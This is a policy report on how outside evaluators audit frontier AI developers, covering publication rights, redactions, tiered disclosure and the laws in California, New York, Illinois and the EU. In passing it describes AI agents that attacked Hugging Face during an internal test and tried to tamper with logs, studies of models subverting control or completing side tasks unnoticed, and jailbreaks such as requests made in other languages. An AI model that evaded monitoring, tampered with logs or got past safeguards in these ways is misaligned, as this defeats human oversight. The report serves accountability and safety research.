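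Some of the people behind these conditions would benefit from them. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) names METR and Miles Brundage's auditing institute as members of the Forum, and the signatories include the heads of Transluce, FAR.AI and SaferAI. Secure funding and privileged access would help all of these organisations. This interest is a reason to examine the funding proposals with some care, but it does not undermine the publication proposals, which would help readers whoever did the evaluation. Many of the signatories are academics with no obvious stake in the business.

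Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, welcomed the companies' promises but warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (30 September 2026) that the exercise "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on actual decisions. It wanted evaluators to verify or falsify specific safety claims and report the results publicly.

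### October: what the companies asked for in private

On 13 October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies feared exposing trade secrets, and that evaluators working inside one company might take proprietary information to a rival. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work, and stopping evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

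Both measures would protect secrets but make the reports worse. An engineer is less likely to admit that a safeguard failed while a colleague from the legal department is listening. Few people are qualified to do this work, so a ban on working for two companies would be a serious constraint, especially if it applied to whole organisations. That broader ban does not seem to have been adopted, since METR had arrangements with both Anthropic and OpenAI by mid-November, but a ban on individuals could still prevent the same person from comparing the two companies.

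Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information a company most wants to protect can be the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. For example, a new training method might be both a commercial advantage and the reason a model has learned to deceive. The company and the evaluator can then disagree in good faith about whether to redact it.

The companies' positions seem to have shifted during the talks. According to Stan's summary of the Reuters report, both still wanted strict control on 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved beyond that demand. Reuters had not yet published its article, so the article did not cause the change, though its reporters may already have been asking questions.

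Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not describe all of its work with evaluators. It said evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods, reached their own findings and decided what to publish, but it kept a right to review and approve new firms' reports while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could say when the cuts were large.

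These replies confirm much of what the anonymous sources alleged. The right to approve a report before publication is editorial control, whatever the reason for it. Anthropic's reason is somewhat reasonable, since a firm unfamiliar with language models could misread a test result and publish an embarrassing mistake. But a right to comment on the draft would let Anthropic correct such mistakes without letting it suppress accurate findings.

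Anthropic's description of its dealings with established evaluators also seems inconsistent with METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report. METR had worked with Anthropic for months by then, yet Anthropic still had a veto over the review. The veto may have come from an older agreement, but a contractual right to publish would give readers more confidence than a company's decision not to use its veto on one occasion.

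According to Stan, Reuters also saw a contract stating that the laboratories already using it let review firms publish confidential details without the company's consent. This would be a much stronger right than either company described, and it would suggest that at least some developers are willing to accept it. Stan does not name the laboratories.

### November: the terms of OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its published protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest, employee discussions and the timing of publication. Two days later, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman had promised. Transluce agrees that its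 access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because OpenAI chose credible partners without being forced to, but he considers Altman's promise unfulfilled.

Transluce and Apollo both disclosed their publication terms in some detail. The table compares those terms with what METR has reported about three of its projects.

| Project | The developer's power over the report | What readers can learn about omissions |
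|---|---|---|
| METR's study of four companies, February to March | Each company could anonymise its non-public information or leave the project | METR explained these rules, but readers cannot tell which company a detail concerns or whether any company left |
| METR's October review of Anthropic's report | Anthropic could veto it | Anthropic made no redactions |
| METR's November work on research speed at Anthropic | Anthropic could redact evidence | METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative |
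| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models | Transluce can say whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

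Far more evidence was redacted from METR's November work than from its October review, partly because METR had seen much more of Anthropic's private data for the November work. An evaluator with deeper access will usually have more to redact, so the number of redactions in a report is a poor measure of how cooperative the company was.

Transluce's team will have access to at least one model that OpenAI has not released, but it can publish results only on released models. If an unreleased model turned out to be the most deceptive of the group, Transluce could publish an accurate report on the others and the public would not learn about the worst one. The danger from such models is real, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were running in an internal test.

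Transluce will give its complete findings, including those results, to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes about redactions or access directly to the committee. The committee can question executives, so it is a forum in Bovens's sense. The public will have no easy way to check whether the committee questioned them.

Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week in May. Apollo can confirm and publish this if it has access to the system's logs. Otherwise, it depends on OpenAI to confirm an embarrassing fact. OpenAI has a legitimate reason for the rule, since employees can be mistaken or talk about things they only half know. An attestation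 would also put the company on record, which could be more useful to a regulator than an anonymous remark. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo described this agreement as an essential part of the pilot. Apollo calls such rights "meta-transparency".

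### December: Apollo's complaint

Apollo was soon complaining in public. The plan was for six of its staff to spend four months inside OpenAI and publish two reports. They would assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert control.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

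For the first stage, OpenAI said it would provide selected models and training checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), relevant data, monitoring records and access to researchers.

In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes both men.

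Nightingale, a non-profit AI safety group, sided with Apollo, writing in a memo that OpenAI was offering less access than it had announced in November, and too little to assess the four claims. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Nightingale's researchers thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told Axios that the company had "walked the walk" on safety, but her statement did not address the scope of Apollo's work.

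If Meinke's description is right, Nightingale's conclusion follows. With access to one part of one model's training, Apollo could test the first claim for that part. It could not find out whether models had attempted subversion during internal use, because that evidence would be in records of how OpenAI's staff use them. Chen's word "initial" suggests that OpenAI may have intended to widen the access later. But in the remarks Faisal quotes, Chen did not say what the access would cover, so outsiders cannot yet tell how far the two sides differ.

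The dispute became public before Apollo had any findings for OpenAI to redact. Editorial control would have been of little use to Apollo if it had no findings to publish. But without the freedom to discuss the conditions it worked under, Apollo might have had to choose between staying quiet and abandoning the project. Using that freedom is risky, because OpenAI still decides how much Apollo sees. Transluce is in a similar position because it hopes to return to OpenAI in early 2027 for a more complete assessment, and the two have not settled the details.

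### Four degrees of disclosure

Charnock and colleagues distinguish four ways of telling the public about an embedded assessment. In the table's invented example, an evaluator has found six weaknesses in a company's monitoring, and the company has fixed four.

| Degree of disclosure | What the public might read |
|---|---|
| No information | Nothing, so readers do not know that an assessment happened |
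| A statement that the review occurred | "An independent evaluator reviewed our monitoring in May." |
| A summary report | "The evaluator found several weaknesses, and we have fixed most of them." |
| A detailed report | What the evaluator tested and how, the evidence for each weakness, the two that remain, and what the evaluator could not examine |

The bare statement may be worse than publishing nothing, because it lets the company benefit from the evaluator's reputation, and many readers will assume that a company would not advertise a review that went badly. The summary is better, but a customer deciding whether to trust the monitoring would want to know about the two unfixed weaknesses, and the word "most" is easy to miss.

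Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed quarterly reports that include any recommendations the company has not yet addressed. The company would see each report before publication and have a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction was material to its conclusions. The company would then publish a follow-up stating which recommendations it intends to adopt and how, and report periodically on its progress. This matters for accountability because the company would have to answer the findings in public, and readers could later compare what it did with what it promised.

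They also want the company to give a specific reason whenever it refuses a request for information. An evaluator could then publish that the reason was missing or weak, which would make it harder for the company to quietly withhold information an assessment needs.

A fixed schedule is also better than publishing when both sides are ready because readers know to ask why if a report due in March does not come out. A company could still avoid a bad report by ending the assessment early, as the four companies in METR's study were allowed to do. Evaluators therefore need the right to announce that an assessment has ended and explain why, without revealing confidential details.

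Quarterly reports may still be too slow, because a model could be released and replaced between two of them. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 69 days after the date on its system card for Mythos 5.1. Charnock and colleagues allow for this by also recommending targeted investigations after serious incidents or material changes.

### Would stricter terms keep auditors out?

Companies admit auditors voluntarily, so they can respond to demanding terms by admitting nobody. They have reasons to be nervous about what an embedded team might find. Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible stock market listings, so a damaging audit report around that time could be extremely expensive.

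The best evidence for flexibility is METR's study of four companies. Its lenient terms may have helped persuade competitors to share information that they would probably not have published alone, though we cannot know how many companies would have taken part if METR had insisted on naming them. An assessment can also make a company safer without informing the public. For example, Anthropic could fix the weaknesses METR found in its monitoring in March whether or not anyone wrote about them.

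But companies need the evaluators too. A favourable report will not convince a sceptical regulator or customer if the evaluator had no power to publish an unfavourable one. Faisal reports that OpenAI has argued against public oversight on the grounds that the industry can keep itself safe by hosting groups such as Apollo. That argument depends on those groups' willingness to vouch for the arrangement, which gives them some bargaining power.

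Outside evaluators will have more bargaining power if they agree on common terms, because otherwise a company can turn away a demanding evaluator and hire a less demanding one. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets out such terms, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions it worked under at OpenAI. The letter's signatories count METR's study of four companies among the early adopters, so the standard evidently leaves room for compromise. It also does not bind a consulting firm that has never signed up to it.

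The negotiations of autumn 2026 are weak evidence of how much companies will accept. OpenAI let in four outside groups within two months of the letter, which suggests that the demands did not deter it. But its terms were narrower than the signatories wanted, and it might have refused stronger terms.

Some publication rights are much less likely to harm a company than others. The right to tell readers that a redaction removed important evidence, or that the company denied access to certain logs, reveals no trade secret. OpenAI has already agreed to versions of this right with Transluce and Apollo, so other evaluators have little reason to accept less. Evaluators should also refuse to let a company approve their conclusions, even if this delays the work, because readers can't learn much from conclusions the company could have suppressed. They can more reasonably negotiate over whether to publish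 all the evidence, provided that someone independent of the company's management can read what the public cannot.

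## What should be kept out of public reports, and who should see it instead?

An evaluator inside an AI company sees information that would be dangerous or unlawful to publish, or would merely lose the company money. Some of these reasons justify withholding much more than others. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a proposed set of standards for safety researchers, recommends separating transparency about evidence from transparency about capabilities. For example, a report can often include an attack's success rate but leave out the prompt that produced it, which is also evidence but could be used by an attacker.

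### Weaknesses, weapons and test questions

If a report explains how to get past a safeguard before the developer has fixed it, anyone can repeat the attack. This is a good reason to withhold the method, but only until the weakness is fixed. It doesn't justify hiding that the safeguard is unreliable, which customers may need to know straight away so that they can add their own checks.

Even an embarrassing lapse is usually safe to describe once it is over. Anthropic's August risk report disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* considered this the most serious thing in the report. The length and scale of a past gap help readers judge the company's controls but are of little use to an attacker.

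The case for permanent redaction is strongest for details that would help someone build a weapon, because they remain dangerous even after the developer fixes or retires the model. An attacker could even use a list of the questions a model answered correctly to work out which of its answers to trust. This argument applies only to technical content, so public safety is a weak reason for a company to remove the number of questions, the danger threshold or the testers' qualifications.

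Even when test questions are harmless, testers keep them private because a model trained on them can learn the answers, and its score then reflects memory rather than ability. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, asks testers what they have done to support transparency when they cannot release everything. Its examples include canaries and cryptographic commitments. A canary is an unusual string of characters that testers put in every copy of a test. Developers can use it to filter the test out of their training data, and a model that can recite it has probably seen the test.

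A tester makes a commitment by running the file of questions through a hash function, which turns it into a short code, and publishing the code. Changing one word in the file would change the code. When the tester retires the test and releases the questions, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the questions have not changed. Nobody can judge the quality of the questions from the code, so an independent expert should read them before the tester releases them.

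### When the trade secret is the safety fact

Companies spend heavily on training methods, and a rival that could read about those methods in a safety report would save much of that money. But to judge how a model is likely to behave, outsiders need to know how the company trained it.

In a report on sabotage risk in summer 2025, Anthropic based its argument partly on the limited abilities of its model Claude Opus 4. One relevant fact was how much more "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) Anthropic had used for it than for an earlier model. That figure could help a safety reviewer judge how different the new model might be, but it could also help a competitor estimate how fast Anthropic was scaling up.

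Anthropic kept the figure out of the public version. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) supported that decision, but listed the figure among the only redactions material to its assessment. After METR recommended summarising what was missing, Anthropic at least told readers that it had shared an estimate with METR.

Information that a company withholds sometimes weakens its own argument. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5, in training and capabilities, that it was very unlikely to have dangerous goals. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) drew on private information about the changes in training, as well as METR's own tests. It concluded that the changes were plausibly too large for the older model's behaviour to provide strong assurance about the new one. METR rated this a minor issue and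 agreed that the overall risk was very low, but people who read only Anthropic's public report could not have known how much the training had changed.

Commercial and safety reasons for redaction overlapped most in METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR reports that Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Almost any convincing evidence of a speedup would interest a rival seeking the same. Helping rivals would cost Anthropic money, and it might also speed up the industry more than safety research can keep up with. Both concerns lead to the same redaction, so outsiders cannot tell which mattered more to Anthropic.

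A company can often publish a less precise version of a sensitive fact. For example, it could write "between two and five times as much effective compute as the previous model". Rivals would learn less than they would from the exact number, and readers would still know that the older model's test results might not carry over. If even a range would reveal too much, the company should say that its public argument depends on evidence readers cannot see.

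### Personal data, legal advice and state secrets

Testers who study how people use a model may read conversations about illnesses, debts and marriages. Even with names removed, an unusual combination of details can identify someone. Privacy is therefore a good reason to withhold transcripts, but it rarely justifies withholding a failure rate or a carefully paraphrased example. The failure may have harmed the same users whose privacy is being protected, and they would want to know about it.

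Legal privilege protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients about legal advice. Without it, a company might not ask its lawyers frank questions about a failed safeguard, for fear that the answers would be disclosed in court. Under American law, a company can lose this protection by showing privileged documents to an outsider, so it may withhold them even from its auditor. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers and evaluators agree beforehand on how to handle legally required disclosures.

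However, legal privilege covers the communication, not the underlying facts. A lawyer's memo on whether a monitoring failure broke the law may be privileged, but putting the dates of the failure in the memo does not make those dates privileged. An auditor who cannot read the memo should still be able to get the dates from the system's logs.

National security can justify withholding more than any of these. Some tests require classified knowledge that a developer does not have, which is one reason the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives for bringing in outsiders. Even confirming that a model's answer was correct could reveal a state secret. But few people are allowed to check whether the secrecy is justified, so officials could also use national security to hide an embarrassing result. Someone with a security clearance and no part in the decision to withhold, such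 as a member of a parliamentary committee, should be able to read the full report.

### One finding, three kinds of reader

Most of these conflicts are easier to manage if different readers see different amounts of information. Under tiered disclosure, the public gets a report without the sensitive details, regulators or vetted researchers get a fuller one, and the auditor sees the raw evidence.

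*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a proposal addressed to a leading machine-learning conference, would give less weight to claims whose evidence is kept private. A claim would have full support if its evidence was public, and "strong but qualified" support if only a confidential panel or approved auditors could examine it. If nobody outside could examine the evidence, researchers could still mention the result but could not use it to argue that a model was below a danger threshold. The panel would also check whether the material was sensitive enough to keep private, so that researchers could not avoid scrutiny by calling everything dangerous.

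Here is an invented example of the three tiers. A company called Averley asks an outside auditor to test the biological safeguards on its new model. The auditor writes 40 requests for help with dangerous laboratory work, disguises them as innocent questions and runs each one five times. The model gives useful help in 18 of the 200 runs, or 9%. Averley had agreed not to release the model unless the true rate was below 2%, so it changes the safeguards. The auditor then repeats all 200 runs, and this time the model gives no useful help.

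| Reader | What the reader receives | What the reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The counts from both tests, the 2% limit, the testers' qualifications and a note of what is missing | Whether the numbers support Averley's conclusion |
| Regulators and vetted researchers | Also the subject of each request, the result for each, the grading rules, and excerpts without laboratory details | Whether the requests resemble real steps towards a weapon, and which ones succeeded |
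| The auditor | Also every prompt and answer, the logs, and the model itself | Whether the tests happened as described, on the same safeguards that customers will get |

A member of the public who knows no biology could still see that Averley has not shown that it met its own limit. No successes in 200 independent runs would give an upper bound on the success rate of about 1.5%, just below the limit. But the auditor used only 40 different requests, running each five times. If all five runs of a request tend to turn out the same way, the effective sample size is closer to 40 and the upper bound is about 7%.

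A vetted researcher could find a different problem. Suppose all 18 successes came from five requests about the most dangerous stage of the work, which the auditor ran 25 times in total. The model helped in 72% of those runs, so the public figure of 9% was accurate but understated the danger. The researcher couldn't publish the requests, but could press Averley to tell the public that the failures were concentrated among the most dangerous requests.

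Only the auditor could discover that the second test ran with an extra filter that Averley had not installed in the product. Even the auditor depends on Averley for complete logs.

Giving more people access also increases the risk of a leak. In *Update on Security at METR*, METR (2026) calls the two attacks on its systems near-misses. Averley would be wise to let the auditor read the prompts only on Averley's premises. But Averley should not have the final say over which researchers count as vetted, because it could then keep out its critics.

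### Making redactions answerable

In its 2025 review, METR valued that Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred, because readers could then be more confident that the rest was intact. METR judged the redactions by their scope, the reasons given, how they balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether the missing information affected METR's disagreements with the report.

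The public version of the Opus 4.6 report had five redactions, each explained in a footnote. Anthropic attributed four to the protection of intellectual property. METR accepted these but noted that one passage contained no intellectual property and was only commercially sensitive. Anthropic attributed the fifth to public safety, and METR would have preferred "public safety and operational security". This small correction is useful because a reader may more readily accept a redaction made to prevent someone from building a weapon than one made to protect the company's own defences.

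METR thought publishing the five redacted passages would not have significantly improved the public's understanding of the risk, but that Anthropic could have released part of one with little downside. Readers can now ask Anthropic why it did not, which they could not have done if METR had approved the redactions as a group.

An auditor can sometimes state in one sentence whether redactions matter. In its study of four companies, METR wrote that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the report noted it. In November, METR instead had to provide a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

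Marked redactions do not alert readers to information that the company never put in the report. For example, Anthropic privately told METR about methodological problems in its experiments on whether Opus 4.6 could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed, and said the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's stealth, but slightly more inclined to expect errors in Anthropic's other experiments. METR mentioned the problems in its review, but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out each piece of information it had shared only in private correspondence.

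*Evaluation Cards* raises the question of how testers deal with unreported results. Auditors should say whether a report's marked redactions matter, and also whether they know of relevant evidence that the report leaves out entirely.

Many redactions should also be temporary. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* would let researchers register a restriction and its reason now, then release the material once the risk has fallen or protections exist. A company could postpone release indefinitely under that rule, so it should name a date or an event that outsiders can verify. For example, it might release test questions when it stops using the test, and training figures after two years. If it wanted more time, it would have to give a new reason. Details that could help someone build a weapon may have to stay redacted permanently, but an independent expert could periodically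 check that the redaction covers nothing else.

### The report that NIST did not publish

Redaction rules cannot help if the whole report stays private. In October 2024, the non-profit Humane Intelligence and a US government partner held a red-teaming exercise at CAMLIS, a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, The Decoder's summary of a Wired investigation, identifies the partner as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

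About 40 researchers attacked four systems, including Meta's Llama and an avatar generator from the company Synthesia, and found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. Llama, for instance, would provide information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. The researchers also tested whether NIST's list of generative AI risks was a useful guide for red teams, and found some of its categories too vague to use.

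The participants wrote a report, but it was not published. One of them confirmed this in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), which noted the timing, January 2025, and invited readers to "draw your own conclusions". People familiar with the matter told Wired that the report was withheld to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such work had already been very difficult under President Biden. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment, according to The Decoder.

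These reasons come mostly from anonymous sources, and the participants had different theories. One suspected political resistance to work on diversity and inclusion. Another suggestion was that the government now cared more about weapons of mass destruction. Some secrecy was legitimate because the report documented working attacks on real products. That would have justified removing the attacks until the companies had fixed the flaws, but not withholding the finding that NIST's categories were vague, which could embarrass NIST but was unlikely to help a criminal.

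In July 2025 the administration's AI action plan called for the same kind of red teaming and for revisions to NIST's framework. The unpublished report would have helped with both.

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) later described how the organisers had recruited testers from the best performers in an earlier online exercise with 457 participants. A year after the event, the paper still called the government partner "undisclosed", and it does not list the 139 attacks. The online exercise was part of a pilot for a NIST programme called ARIA. NIST published a report on that pilot in November 2025, which *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues) summarises as covering seven applications from five organisations. NIST was therefore willing to publish some red-teaming work, so a general policy of secrecy is less likely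 to explain its silence about the conference exercise.

If NIST had published even one page giving the number of attacks, its reason for withholding them and a date for reviewing the decision, outsiders could have argued about whether the reason was good instead of having to rely on leaks.

### Trusting the people who read the rest

*Frontier AI Auditing* argues that public transparency alone cannot be enough, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. It notes that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they hire to attack their systems.

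Confidentiality is the better of these two arguments for secrecy. Averley should not publish its 40 requests, even if many biologists would like to read them. The need for expertise is a weaker argument because most experts work for neither the developer nor its auditor. If the evidence is hard to interpret, more of them should see it. They might disagree, but the public would learn more from an open disagreement than from a single verdict.

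Cotra doubts that the verdict would deserve much trust. Companies publish results on tests of alignment, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safe or merely taught it to do well on those tests. Even an auditor who has read every confidential file may not know. Brinsa complained that the public had received "the verdict without the evidence" from the November assessment.

The public can therefore rely on an intermediary more for some questions than for others. An auditor with access to the logs can find out whether a filter was on in May, and an honest answer is almost as useful to the public as the logs themselves. But an auditor's answer about whether a company's next model will remain under human control is partly opinion, so readers need the reasoning and as much of the evidence as the company can safely release.

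Release dates would also let the public check what intermediaries say about withheld material. METR has said that the public would learn little from the five passages missing from the Opus 4.6 report. If Anthropic released four of them in 2028, keeping back only the one it withheld for public safety, readers could see whether METR was right about those four and decide how much to trust its next such assurance.

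## What do laws and government agreements require to be published?

Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily gave evaluators access during 2026 and negotiated what the evaluators could publish, but the law now requires other disclosures. California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish safety information since January 2026. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027, and the European Union's AI Act covers many of the same companies. Under all of these laws, some of the most useful information goes only to officials, and only Illinois will require developers to publish an outside auditor's report.

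### Four laws side by side

The table measures a model's training in operations, the individual calculations that a computer performs.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois: SB 315 | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Essentially the same | The same | Providers of general-purpose models; the safety duties cover models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
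| What the public gets | A safety framework, and a report with each new model that summarises risk assessments | Much the same | Much the same, plus a summary and redacted copy of a yearly audit | A summary of the training data; under the Code, some summaries of safety documents |
| What only officials get | Serious incidents, usually within 15 days; summaries of risks from internal use | Serious incidents within 72 hours; summaries of risks from internal use | Serious incidents within 72 hours; summaries of risks from internal use | The full framework and model report; serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
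| Must outsiders test or audit? | No, but developers must disclose how far outsiders were involved | No, with the same disclosure | Yes, a yearly audit of compliance, but no compulsory outside testing of models | Under the Code, outsiders must usually test the model |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
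| Dates | In force since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Duties since 2 August 2025 and fines since 2 August 2026; models already on the market have until August 2027 |

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law. The laws in California, New York and Illinois are now so similar that they amount to "a de facto national compliance standard", according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. They can also affect models used in other states, because developers don't usually build a separate version for each state.

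The penalties differ far more. For a company with a yearly turnover of $20 billion, a 3% penalty is $600 million, 200 times the largest single penalty in New York or Illinois. State penalties apply to each violation, so they could add up, but a company of that size could pay several without much trouble.

The state laws also cover a narrow range of harms. Illinois, following California, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Harm that a chatbot does to its users one at a time falls outside this definition, as would most of the cheating that Gray Swan measured, so a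 developer could leave both out of its reports and still comply.

### What reaches the public

Under the state laws, a large developer must publish a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risk. It must also publish a transparency report no later than the release of each new frontier model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The developer can meet the reporting requirement by including this information in a system card, which companies used to publish voluntarily.

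However, a summary can be so short that readers have almost nothing to check. A developer could write only that it tested for biological risk, found the risk acceptable and used no outside evaluators. None of the state laws requires the sample sizes, prompts or thresholds on the STREAM checklist. Illinois wants the summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". That will help researchers compare many companies, but it won't make a vague claim easier to verify.

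Incident reports go mostly to officials. An Illinois developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. Journalists cannot obtain the report through a freedom of information request. The agency's first public report is due by January 2029 and will contain only anonymised, aggregated information. Readers might therefore not learn about an incident in early 2027 until almost two years later, and they would not find out which company was involved.

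Some alarming events may not count as incidents. Three of the four categories in the Illinois law require actual harm, such as a death or injury after someone steals a model's weights. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit that behaviour. Suppose agents repeated the July attack on Hugging Face after the law took effect. The developer could argue that nobody was hurt and that the agents were taking a hacking test. The state could reply that the test was not designed to make them tamper with logs, as some of OpenAI's agents tried to do. The company would have to tell the state only if the state's argument prevailed, and it would not have to tell the public in either case.

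The EU's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest models to test them, including by adversarial testing, but lets them choose who does it. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance and goes further than the Act. A company that signs its safety chapter must give the European Commission's AI Office its full safety framework and, for each model, a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable.

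Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it is at least as safe as a model that has already been through the process, or the company has searched for suitable evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter a lot while evaluators are scarce. Any evaluators' reports go to the AI Office with the company's own, on terms that let the evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. The Commission can also test a model itself or appoint experts to do so.

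The European public gets much less, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. Europeans may learn more from the system cards that companies publish to comply with California law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025. Meta declined, so it has to show another way that it complies with the Act.

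### Illinois's compulsory audit

New York City requires published audits of hiring software, and the EU requires them of large online platforms. Illinois extended the idea to frontier AI when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It is the first US state law to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill passed with support from both parties, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

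The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. A company that becomes a large developer later gets 90 days to do so. The auditor must be competent, have experience working with people who understand the safety of frontier models, and follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". That phrase has a clear meaning in accounting, but Cotra's objection applies to frontier AI, which has no settled methods for measuring some of the most important risks. The first auditors will therefore have a lot of freedom to decide what a proper audit is.

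Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The company can pay for the audit, but the payment cannot depend on the results. These rules exclude an auditor that owns shares in its client, but they are less clear about a consulting firm that earns far more from other work for the client than from the audit, because the Act does not define "financial interest". They also don't cover friendships between auditors and the company's staff, although the auditor must disclose conflicts of interest in its report.

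The company must provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. It can restrict note-taking, demand confidentiality and insist that the auditor read the materials on its premises. The auditor is still in a much stronger position than METR was in October, when it reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report from the internal version alone. But the Act refers to "materials" and does not expressly give the auditor a right to interview employees or run tests on the models. A determined auditor could argue that it needs both to do the job, but the audit could also be completed by reading documents.

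The auditor's report must contain:

- a description of whether the company has substantially complied
- any material deviations, with an explanation and recommendations
- a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including which senior staff are responsible for them
- the names of those who worked on the audit, and any conflicts of interest
- the methods used and the kinds of information reviewed
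- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

The company must post a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report on its website within 30 days of receiving it. This deadline prevents the indefinite delays that evaluators have worried about in their private agreements, at least once the report exists. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports could arrive well after the duty begins.

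A company that skips the audit risks a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. METR's six-day investigation of the Hugging Face attack used computing that would have cost an ordinary customer about $400,000, so a thorough yearly audit could plausibly cost more than the first penalty. The bad publicity from refusing a compulsory audit may deter companies more than the penalty does.

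### A company's own rules, and its own redactions

The audit covers the duties in one section of the Act, the most important of which is to write and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, security for model weights and the use of outside assessors. The Act doesn't set the thresholds or specify how good the safeguards must be.

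Suppose one company promises not to release a model if outside testers can get past its biological safeguards in more than 2% of attempts. It measures 3%, decides the difference is unimportant and releases the model anyway. A second company promises to "consider appropriate testing", holds a short meeting and does no testing. The auditor should report a material deviation at the first company and could find that the second had complied. Yet the first company's model may well be safer, because it was at least tested.

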